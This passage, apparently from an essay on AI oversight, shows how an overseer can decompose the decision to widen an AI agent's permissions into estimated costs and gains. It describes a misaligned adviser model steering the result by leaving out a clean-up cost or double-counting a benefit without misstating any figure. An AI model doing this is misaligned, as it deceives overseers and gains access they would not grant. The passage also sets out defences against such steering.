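Leaving out a component can lead to the wrong decision even if every answer is exact. Suppose an uncaught incident costs $30,000 instead of $50,000, and the other four figures stay the same. The expected loss is then $24 per task, R is 1.25, and the formula favours wider permissions. But the formula assumes that a caught incident costs nothing. If staff spend $10,000 cleaning up each one, the overseer should add 0.002 × 0.6 × $10,000 = $12 to the expected loss. R then falls to 0.83, so the overseer should not widen permissions.

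The overseer would not discover this mistake by getting more accurate answers to the original five questions, or by asking more models the same questions. An honest adviser asked to consider the whole decision might have mentioned the clean-up work, but the overseer asked only the five questions. The risk is greatest in fields the overseer knows least about, where it also most needs an adviser.

Choosing good components takes some skill. In the 1975 experiment, two of the researchers and another professor prepared the questions without knowing the true answers. They looked for components that mattered about equally, that people would know something about, and that could be combined with simple arithmetic. In a follow-up, Armstrong and colleagues had 11 people choose their own components for two problems and compared them with 11 who used a prepared list. Those who chose their own did worse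 on both problems, although the groups were too small for the differences to be significant.

Letting the adviser write the list may improve it, but it also lets a misaligned adviser steer the result without misstating any number. The adviser could leave out the clean-up cost or count a benefit twice. Suppose it proposes adding the value of finishing each task sooner, which it correctly puts at $20, bringing the total gain to $50 per task. If most of that value comes from the same half hour of staff time that the formula already counts, the true gain is less than $50. The overseer would still divide $50 by the honestly estimated expected loss of $40, get 1.25 and widen the permissions.

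It is safer for the overseer to write the first list, ask several different models what is missing, and investigate each suggestion before adding it to the formula. A model trying to gain wider permissions may not mention the clean-up cost, but the overseer needs only one of the others to mention it. The overseer can guard against double counting by asking whether each proposed benefit would remain if the others were zero. If the $20 would disappear when the agent saved no staff time, it shouldn't be in the sum.

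The overseer can also apply the finished formula to old decisions whose results it knows. If the formula repeatedly approves permissions that turned out badly, even with correct figures for all five components, the formula is probably missing something. This check works best for ordinary costs, such as cleaning up after incidents, because they appear in many past cases, whereas a rare disaster may not appear in any.
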